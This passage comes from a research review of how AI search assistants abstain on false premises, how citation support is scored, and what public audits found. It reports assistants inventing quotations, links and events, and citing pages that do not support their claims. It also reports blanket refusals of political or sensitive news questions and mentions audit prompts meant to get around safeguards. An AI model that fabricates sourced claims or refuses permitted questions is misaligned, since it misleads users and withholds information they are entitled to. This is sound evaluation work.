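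The over-searching results cast some doubt on this explanation. Without search, models abstained on false premises about five points more often than on unknown answers, but the gap disappeared when they could search. If contradicting pages were the main reason for the gap, search should have widened it. Parametric memory may matter more, since a model can reject the tiger question without looking anything up. HopRefusalBench can't test this because it breaks its results down by type of flaw only for runs with search. The prediction for Dock Hill stays much the same, because nothing in a model's memory contradicts the strike either.

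Two other differences could affect abstention in opposite ways. The wording of a question about the 2050 Olympics shows that nobody knows the answer, while a question about an old strike looks answerable. But an unfamiliar name can prompt a model to abstain, as it often did in the closed-book tests.

*From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. One of its tasks is to give the main arguments of a report that doesn't exist, such as one by Goldman Sachs on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. A search would find neither the report nor a page saying it doesn't exist. A system passed if it rejected the premise. GPT-5 graded the replies, and human experts checked the grades.

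| Invented reports rejected | Without search | With search | Deep research product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.7% | 52.2% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI | 60.9% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Doubao | 34.8% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 30.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

These drops are far larger than the average effect in the over-searching study, as expected if the inference is correct. However, the percentages imply that there were only about 23 questions. For Qwen, GPT-5 and Doubao, the researchers also used the developer interface without search and the public website with it, so hidden instructions or different model versions could account for part of the gap. Claude showed no drop. Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.8% without search, and the newer Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with it.

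The invented reports also had a famous name attached, Goldman Sachs. A search for that name returns plenty of real research on related subjects, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a familiar name can make a model less likely to abstain. Dock Hill has no connection to a famous name, and Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial assistants abstain on invented names. The inference therefore seems stronger for a false episode involving a well-known person or institution than for an isolated name that matches nothing.

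AI systems with search can reject invented reports even when a famous name is attached. Grok's deep research product rejected 82.6% of them, or about 19 of 23. But none of the 16 systems, including Grok, passed a related task that asked for the same figure from several companies' reports, some of which didn't contain it.

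## Studies of whether citations support the answer and shaped it

If an assistant gives an end date for the Dock Hill strike and links to a page, the user can open the page and look for the date. Researchers have run this check on thousands of answers and can usually tell whether a page supports a statement, but finding out whether the model got the statement from that page takes a different kind of experiment. Almost all the questions in these studies concern real subjects, so the studies measure how well links work as a check, not how often assistants invent events.

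### How researchers score citations

To score an answer, researchers split it into claims, usually one per sentence, and download the cited pages. A person or another language model then judges whether the pages support each claim. Two percentages summarise the results:

citation recall = supported claims ÷ all claims that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

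Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined citation recall and citation precision for AI search engines. They required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but that would lower its precision.

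A made-up answer about Dock Hill shows how the scoring works. Pages A and C are histories of the 1984–85 miners' strike, and page B is about the dock strike of July 1984. None of them mentions Dock Hill.

| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Supported? | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| British miners went on strike in March 1984. | A, C | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The Dock Hill miners joined them in July. | A, B | No | 0 of 2 |
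| The national strike ended on 3 March 1985. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The Dock Hill miners went back the same day. | None | No | – |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The scoring catches both false sentences, but an answer can have a high average and still contain false sentences. If this answer had six more true sentences about the national strike, each with one accurate citation, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 82%, and the answer would still contain an invented strike.

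If a spoof article described the fabricated Dock Hill strike, an answer that repeated and cited it would score 100% on both measures. A correct denial could score much lower. "There was no strike at Dock Hill" would count as unsupported, because nobody has published a page saying so. The more cautious "I found no record of one" would probably not be scored at all, because Liu and colleagues leave out statements that a system makes about itself.

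Liu and colleagues also count two citations as accurate when each page supports only half of a sentence, as long as together they support all of it. This is reasonable for a sentence listing two health benefits of cycling. But if a sentence merges two events into one, the judge must also check that some page connects the two halves.

### AI search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues had human judges score Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries each in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

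Recall was lower when the web was less likely to contain a direct answer. It was 63.4% for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia, 53.4% for those with no answer there, and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Liu and colleagues suspect that when the retrieved pages don't answer the question, the systems write sentences that no page supports. They didn't test this directly, but the experiments with missing answers give reason to expect it. Three of the four products answered more than 99% of the queries, so they rarely declined to answer.

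One query was how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. Search could find her total and facts about the group's awards, but no page that gave the answer. Answers to such questions were often awkward collections of statements from different sources. An assistant that answered a question about Dock Hill this way could easily merge two strikes into one.

Accurate citations didn't guarantee a relevant answer either. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%), apparently because it often copied or closely paraphrased its sources. But when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution and cited their sources accurately.

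The judges rated each answer's usefulness before they examined its citations, and gave an average of 4.5 out of 5. Evidently, unsupported sentences don't make an answer look unhelpful. Liu and colleagues also report that products with more accurate citations got lower usefulness ratings, but the correlation of −0.96 is based on only four products.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an audit that the AI company Oumi carried out for The New York Times. Oumi entered SimpleQA questions into Google, saved the AI Overviews and downloaded the text they cited. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

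Oumi analysed 1,609 overviews generated by Gemini 3. For 158 questions, it could also compare them with earlier overviews from Gemini 2.

| Share of all overviews | Gemini 3, all 1,609 | Gemini 2, matched 158 | Gemini 3, matched 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 52% | 37% | 56% |

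The 39% figure reflects a strict standard, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole overview. The overviews contained about three claims each, and the cited text supported 67% of all claims. If each claim had a 67% chance of support regardless of the others, only 30% of three-claim overviews would pass. An overview could also fail because of a minor detail that is true but missing from the cited text.

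In the overviews that gave a wrong answer, the cited text still supported roughly half of the claims, so a reader who checked one claim at random could easily be reassured. The breakdown doesn't show how often the supported claim was the wrong answer itself.

In the matched comparison, errors fell by about eight questions, which could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives stronger evidence of an improvement, with accuracy rising from 85% to 91% across two rounds of 4,326 searches. The increase in unsupported claims affects about 30 of the 158 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Google may have also changed how it chooses and displays links when it changed the model.

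In Oumi's diagram, 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 answers, but The Decoder presents them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't represent what people search for and that some of its answers are wrong. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected selection of about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by about three percentage points or less. That is a good reply to the complaint about wrong answers, which wouldn't affect judgements of whether citations support a response anyway. It doesn't address the complaint about realism, because both sets contain the same type of difficult factual question.

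The scraping is probably a bigger problem for the support figures. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi kept only the questions where every citation did so and it could find the text. It then judged support from those passages alone, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the page. According to an extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, the Times described the answers that failed this test as linking to websites that didn't completely support them, which is more than the test established. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may also have read other parts of the pages, or sources that Google doesn't display.

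Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi, which Webb's article promotes. Oumi hadn't released HallOumi++ at the time, and the reported hand check of the model's judgements covers only 25 accurate overviews. The evidence that Gemini 3 got about nine in ten of these questions right is fairly strong, but the evidence that a third of its claims lacked support is weaker. Someone reading whole pages would probably find a smaller share unsupported.

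### Deep research reports

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several deep research systems and ordinary AI search in August 2025. It compared every statement in an answer with every source the system listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This distinguishes a statement that cites the wrong source from one that no listed source supports. If the Dock Hill answer had cited page B for the end of the national strike, the citation would be wrong, but page A would still support the statement.

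| System | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The ranking may be roughly right, but the exact figures are less certain. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had any support. Most of the accurate citations must therefore belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The judge considered more than three quarters of Perplexity's statements irrelevant, which seems high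 for a research report.

The judge, by default GPT-5, made about 80,000 decisions on support. On a sample of 100, its decisions correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators. GPT-5's deep research product did best, and the judge may have been biased towards its own style. The researchers also couldn't read about 15% of the linked pages, mostly because of paywalls or dead links. More than half of the 303 questions were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and results for these may differ considerably from results for questions about dates.

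*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 newer models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of cited claims that passed a fact check against the page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence for a particular date.

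Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger of the two Google models tested, scored 49%.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims that passed | Claude Opus 4.6, claims that passed |
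|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links remained relevant at every level, so the extra searching doesn't seem to have led to pages on the wrong topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page, which fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that systems make far more mistakes when they summarise several pages together. But a model that can search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The paper doesn't give how many claims are behind each percentage, and reports based on two calls may contain very few.

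The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage applied to all the uncited sentences before it. A report with one link after three sentences could therefore fail on two sentences that the link was not meant to support.

Scores from different audits aren't comparable and can't show a trend, because the tasks and scoring rules differ too much. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research product to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality.

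A low score can also have different causes. In the three open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They traced each unsupported sentence back through the system's notes to find where the problem began. In MS-Agent, about 11% of the errors were statements that the inputs didn't support. Most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations, and some links pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source.

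TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, unsupported content, which made up about 95% of its errors. Its final writing stage repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that didn't contain them. An invented date with a real link would be the same kind of error. Hirsch and colleagues also found a case in AI-Q where an early stage made up a claim and later stages passed it on accurately. When this happens, the model writing the report has a note that appears to confirm the claim.

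### Did the cited page produce the answer?

An assistant could pass all of these checks and still have answered from parametric memory, adding a suitable link afterwards. To test for this, researchers change what the model reads and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They ran the original version of the test in the Heath Ledger example, pasting a short phrase from the model's answer onto the end of a different passage and asking again.

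When Command R+ repeated the phrase in an answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for relevant passages it had not previously cited and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with an important addition. They measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the pasted words. The choice of passage made a large difference:

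- For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the pasted words attracted a citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages.
- For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, it cited them again in 79–90% of cases. That looks like a dramatic effect, but the figure was 100% without the pasted words, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited.

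They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two were about as easy to mislead as the original, and the third may have been slightly worse, so this kind of training evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the right page. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more.

A model could read the right passage, use it and then link to the wrong one, so the pasted-phrase test doesn't show that the answer came from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and identified components that cause it to add a citation. These components relied heavily on whether the document and the question mention the same names. That would make the model more likely to cite a page about a famous union leader for a false story about that leader.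 They studied only one model, which read one document at a time, and didn't trace how it produced the answer itself.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether the answer came from the passages. They picked a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that then gives the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original number probably relied on memory.

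When the researchers altered passages to say that the first iPhone came out in 1967, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false date. When they changed a date for the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the passages.

Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these answers carried a citation, about the same proportion as answers taken from the passages. A citation therefore gave almost no indication of whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

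The percentages depend heavily on the test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a heading. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate was 4.6% when the false date was only two to five years from the real one, and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the higher rates partly measure common sense. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model often repeated the false date while warning that the source might be wrong.

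Abbas and colleagues then tested four automatic support checkers, and none reliably distinguished answers from memory from answers based on the passages. In all 35 of the Qwen2.5-7B answers from memory, the cited passages lacked the number in the answer. The main checker still rated these claims as better supported, on average, than the others, apparently because it matched the subject and failed to detect the conflicting number. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, which is plausible in ordinary use but can't be the reason here, because they had removed the original number from every passage.

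A checker that confuses 1037 with 1866 would do little to catch an invented strike that has been given a real strike's date. The checkers were small models, though, and the larger models used in the audits to judge whether citations support the answer may do better.

Another method is to remove a document and see whether the answer changes. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a system cited exactly the two articles it should have cited. Yet removing one of them had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example, and a change in the citations alone isn't evidence that the document shaped the answer. Removal can also miss a real influence, because the model may get the same fact from another passage or from memory.

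None of these experiments involved an invented event, but the replacement test would work well on one. If an assistant said the Dock Hill strike ended on 3 March 1985, a researcher could change that date to 10 March on the page about the national strike and ask again. If the answer also changed to 10 March, the model must have taken the date from the page. If the answer stayed the same, the date more likely came from the model's memory.

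### What users and outside auditors can check

Even an accurate link helps only readers who open it. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that users might not check the links, especially when an answer sounds confident. Webb mentions a study that found a drop of more than 50% in visits to media sites between early 2024 and early 2026. The drop is consistent with people reading only the summary, but it is indirect evidence because total visits don't measure how often people who see an AI answer click on its sources, or whether they click more when a claim looks doubtful.

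Outsiders can measure support in a commercial product because they need only the answer and the cited pages, which are usually both public. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because an auditor would need to know everything the model read and be able to change one part while keeping the rest the same. Google doesn't reveal the full text it gives Gemini for an AI Overview. Live search results may also change between two attempts, so an edit to a page might not be the reason the answer changed.

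Researchers can partly test a commercial product by giving its model their own passages through the developer interface. The replacement test would work there because it needs only a second answer, but it would leave out the product's search system and hidden instructions. The best method that Abbas and colleagues found for detecting answers from memory without the replacement test compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, and they note that closed models don't provide these probabilities. Even on open models, the method mostly detected whether the model already knew the fact rather than whether it had used that knowledge.

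## Audits and reported cases from assistants in public use

Journalists, fact-checkers and academics have audited commercial assistants, mostly by typing in questions and checking the answers. They asked about real news, real news with one detail changed, and false stories that were already circulating. None of them asked about an event like the Dock Hill strike.

### Finding a news article or admitting failure

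In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a task likely to cause retrieval misses. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied a passage from each, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Google returned the original article in its first three results for every passage, but some publishers blocked some of the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

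The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reported that the tools it tested gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, when declining would often have been the right response. The share ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

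The paid assistants Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more articles right than their free counterparts. They also got more wrong, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer where the free versions declined.

In CJR's audit, 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages. An invented link to a news story is a small fabricated event, because it implies that a publisher ran the story. But CJR counts fabricated and broken links together, and a real address with one wrong character would also lead to an error page. The researchers asked for publication dates but didn't grade them, so the audit doesn't measure how often the tools made up dates.

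### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, covers more typical use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, put 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

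The audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy problems (20%). Gemini greatly raised the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other three assistants. This was often because it gave no link to a specific page. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18–22% of their answers.

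The 20% includes errors other than invention, such as misquotations, misstated laws, and answers that named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, lists fabricated facts as one of eight kinds of accuracy error, but doesn't give the frequency of each kind. The broadcasters had all covered most of the subjects, and they weren't trying to trick the assistants.

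The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round from December 2024. The EBU takes this as a sign that they have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well. That may be true, but 12 of the 13 refusals in the earlier round came from Gemini. The Tow Center's researchers found in February 2025 that Gemini was declining questions that seemed political, with a standard message about elections and public figures. In the 2025 round, Copilot called one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, off-limits. These refusals look like blocks on sensitive subjects rather than admissions that a search had found nothing. The drop in refusals is therefore a poor measure of whether assistants recognise gaps in their evidence.

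### What the assistants added

The broadcasters' examples are still valuable because they show assistants adding false events that the user never mentioned, which experiments with invented names can't capture.

When the BBC asked about bird flu, ChatGPT said that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had prevention zones where farmers must keep poultry indoors. The zones covered all of England, Scotland and Wales, and farmers in the places named were not under an order to keep poultry indoors at the time. The BBC page that ChatGPT cited didn't contain the claim. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked whether Turkey was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.

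In a response to the BBC, Copilot presented an old event as current. It generated the claim that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. The page was real and described a trial, so a reader could catch the error only by noticing the date.

Perplexity's answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham is the case most similar to Dock Hill. The strike was real, but Perplexity appears to have invented two quotations, which it attributed to the Unite union and the city council, and it reworded a third. An invented quotation is an invented event because it reports that somebody said something. Across all the assistants, journalists found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included them.

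In one answer, Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation as the source for a statement about Greenland. The statement may well have been true, but an invented one could get a citation in the same way.

Assistants also denied events that had happened. When the Finnish and Portuguese broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it told both that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The Portuguese answer had no links, so Gemini may not have searched. A similar reply would have suited the Dock Hill question, but an assistant that habitually challenges questions can also deny real events.

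Perplexity made a related mistake after finding nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. The broadcaster's evaluator pointed out that a lack of coverage does not show whether an event happened.

### News questions with one false detail

In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions each, based on same-day BBC reporting from six regional services. The chatbots got 1,497 of 12,600 answers wrong, or about 12%. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, summarises the results for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

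Three language models then classified the errors. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page about a related subject, for which the facts were different. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site. Average accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and 88.9–91.3% for the other five services. Suzgun and Zou attribute this gap to the search results, since the chatbots read Hindi fluently.

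A search for Dock Hill can only end in one of these two ways. Together they accounted for more than 70% of the audit's errors, even though every question had an answer in that day's news.

Over four days, the researchers also added one false detail to each question from the US and Canadian set, which implies about 100 questions per chatbot. For instance, a question might attribute a statement to the wrong person. The four chatbots tested this way had answered 88–96% of the ordinary questions correctly.

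| Questions with a false detail | Chatbot pointed out the false detail | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | not given | 19% |

Gemini must have pointed out the false detail but still chosen a wrong answer on at least 25% of the questions, and Claude on at least 32%. Models in the closed-book and misplaced-passage experiments failed in much the same way. GPT-5 did about as well as random guessing, if the altered questions kept the five options described in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the article.

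Grok scored highest because its search often found the correct facts, even when it didn't detect the false premise in the question. This helps only if there is a true version of the story to find. For an event that never happened, the chatbot has to detect the false premise, and Grok did this least often of the three chatbots with published figures.

### False claims that are already online

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims that have already spread. Each round uses ten claims, and NewsGuard writes three prompts for each (Euronews, 2025): a neutral one, one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers per round. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots across two years. The debunking figures below were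 calculated by subtraction.

| Share of answers | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond to the claim | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The headline is accurate but omits the rise in debunking. The combined share of false answers and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%, according to a NewsGuard press release (2025). If non-responses count as abstentions under the penalty scoring described earlier, the 2024 chatbots score higher than the 2025 ones when k exceeds about 0.82.

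NewsGuard blames a trade-off in which chatbots that gained live web search stopped declining prompts but began to draw on a web that propagandists had filled with falsehoods. The experimental finding that search can weaken abstention makes this plausible. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that in the same year companies gave chatbots web access, they also trained them to decline fewer prompts.

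Greater willingness to answer could explain the whole shift. If the chatbots handled the prompts they answered in 2024 as before and also began answering the other 31%, they would have had to repeat the false claim in 17 of every 31 newly answered prompts to produce the 2025 figures. That is a higher error rate than on the prompts they were already answering, but they may well have been declining the harder ones.

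Search access alone also doesn't explain the results for individual chatbots. Perplexity was already a search engine in August 2024, when it debunked every claim. A year later it repeated 46.67% of the claims, or 14 of 30, according to The Decoder. Claude gained web search in 2025, but Axios reports that its rate stayed the same. The Decoder gives that rate as 10%, or three answers. With numbers this small, a single chatbot's result can change a lot by chance. The claims presumably changed between rounds too, since they come from current news.

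NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims, not whether they invent them. The company chooses claims because they are spreading, so a search will usually find pages that support them. In June 2025, it asked 11 chatbots about Chinese military cargo planes that had supposedly flown to Iran. Six confirmed the flights, which had not taken place. According to NewsGuard, false reports dominated the search results because newspapers such as The Telegraph had carried the story. Telling the chatbots to trust only reputable sites would probably not have helped, since The Telegraph scores 75 out of 100 on NewsGuard's own reliability scale and another outlet that ran the story scores 100.

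The scoring also assumes that a refutation is possible. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response, one of its two kinds of failure. That makes sense for a claim that fact-checkers have already refuted, but for the Dock Hill strike, such a reply would be among the better answers.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of their answers in January 2026. The drop from an earlier 35% may not mean the chatbots improved, because the claims and the set of chatbots had changed, and the rate in the June 2025 round was already 28.5%. In May 2026, NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary gives no rate.

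### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The American public radio network and NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the event was real. In mid-July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

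The chatbots debunked the stories in about three quarters of their answers (roughly 135 of 180). To count as a debunking, an answer had to begin with a correct reply or a direct challenge, analyse the premise or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

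NPR then counted how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. The test was lenient towards search engines, which passed if even one relevant link on the first page didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood. Someone who opened only the top link could still have been misled, so the chatbots' advantage may be larger than measured.

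The result doesn't contradict NewsGuard's own audits. NPR used no malicious prompts and left out Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, the two chatbots with the highest rates in August 2025. Companies had also released newer models in the meantime. Any of these differences could account for a gap of several percentage points.

NewsGuard had already written a fact check of every story in the test, but nobody has written one for the Dock Hill strike. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools are less accurate when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

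Some of the failed responses included partial warnings. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to a 2025 report in the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published such a report, but a pro-Russian network had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

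### Before and after a fact check

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing what happens to AI models' answers when a correction appears online. Its reporters asked several models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models through the developer interface, and recorded 39 major errors in five months.

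The 39 entries in the charity's list can't give an error rate, because the charity doesn't say how many questions it asked and one entry can cover several models. Of these entries, 33 date from before the fact checks, and about 27 of those concern a picture or video that a model misidentified. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. A model that couldn't open a link would have had to guess from whatever text it had, which might explain why one model described a picture of a supposed rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and another described it as a car boot sale.

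After a fact check appeared, the models often corrected themselves and cited it. For example, all the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window changed their answers. These cases support the finding by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues that models abstain more when they find pages giving a reason for doubt. They are in one way better evidence, because the question stays the same while the web changes. But two Gemini models continued to accept an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

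Some of the corrections might have happened anyway. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a separate project that asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer. If answers can change from one day to the next without a new fact check, comparing answers before and after a fact check requires a control group of questions that nobody fact-checked in between.

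Google told Full Fact that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had presumably published its articles by then, which would have made the claims easier to debunk. Google also objected that the trial had used outdated models, which is a reasonable complaint about two of the three.

### Individual cases

The best-known invented event in this field comes from a 2024 UNESCO report on AI and the Holocaust. The report says that ChatGPT made up a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis supposedly ran campaigns to drown Jews in rivers and lakes. ChatGPT usually answered from training alone then, so the case is probably evidence about parametric memory and is now mainly of historical interest. Its value as evidence also depends on whether the user's prompt had already mentioned drowning.

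In a more recent case, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that an intelligence report based on a chatbot's output contained a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. The case resembles the Chinese flights to Iran if the chatbot searched and found a page with this claim, but it is closer to the Dock Hill strike if the chatbot didn't search or found only pages about other ships. The false report alone doesn't show which happened, and whoever turned the chatbot's output into an intelligence report could also have introduced errors.

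Full Fact recorded a case with the precise date and place typical of a fabricated event. Shown a post with a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT said the footage matched a clip that the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, showing a fire in a residential building on "Corkidi Street" in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated the footage to October 2024. The video was certainly from Glasgow, but ChatGPT may have conflated it with a real fire in Tel Aviv on that date rather than invented one. The matching month suggests that the two models shared a source, though it could be a coincidence.

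It isn't clear whether ChatGPT searched before giving that answer. Some models in the trial evidently could search, because they cited fact checks that had just appeared. In one such case, a Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Jung and Gonen saw a similar pattern without search, but in the Gemini case the falsehood came from the web.

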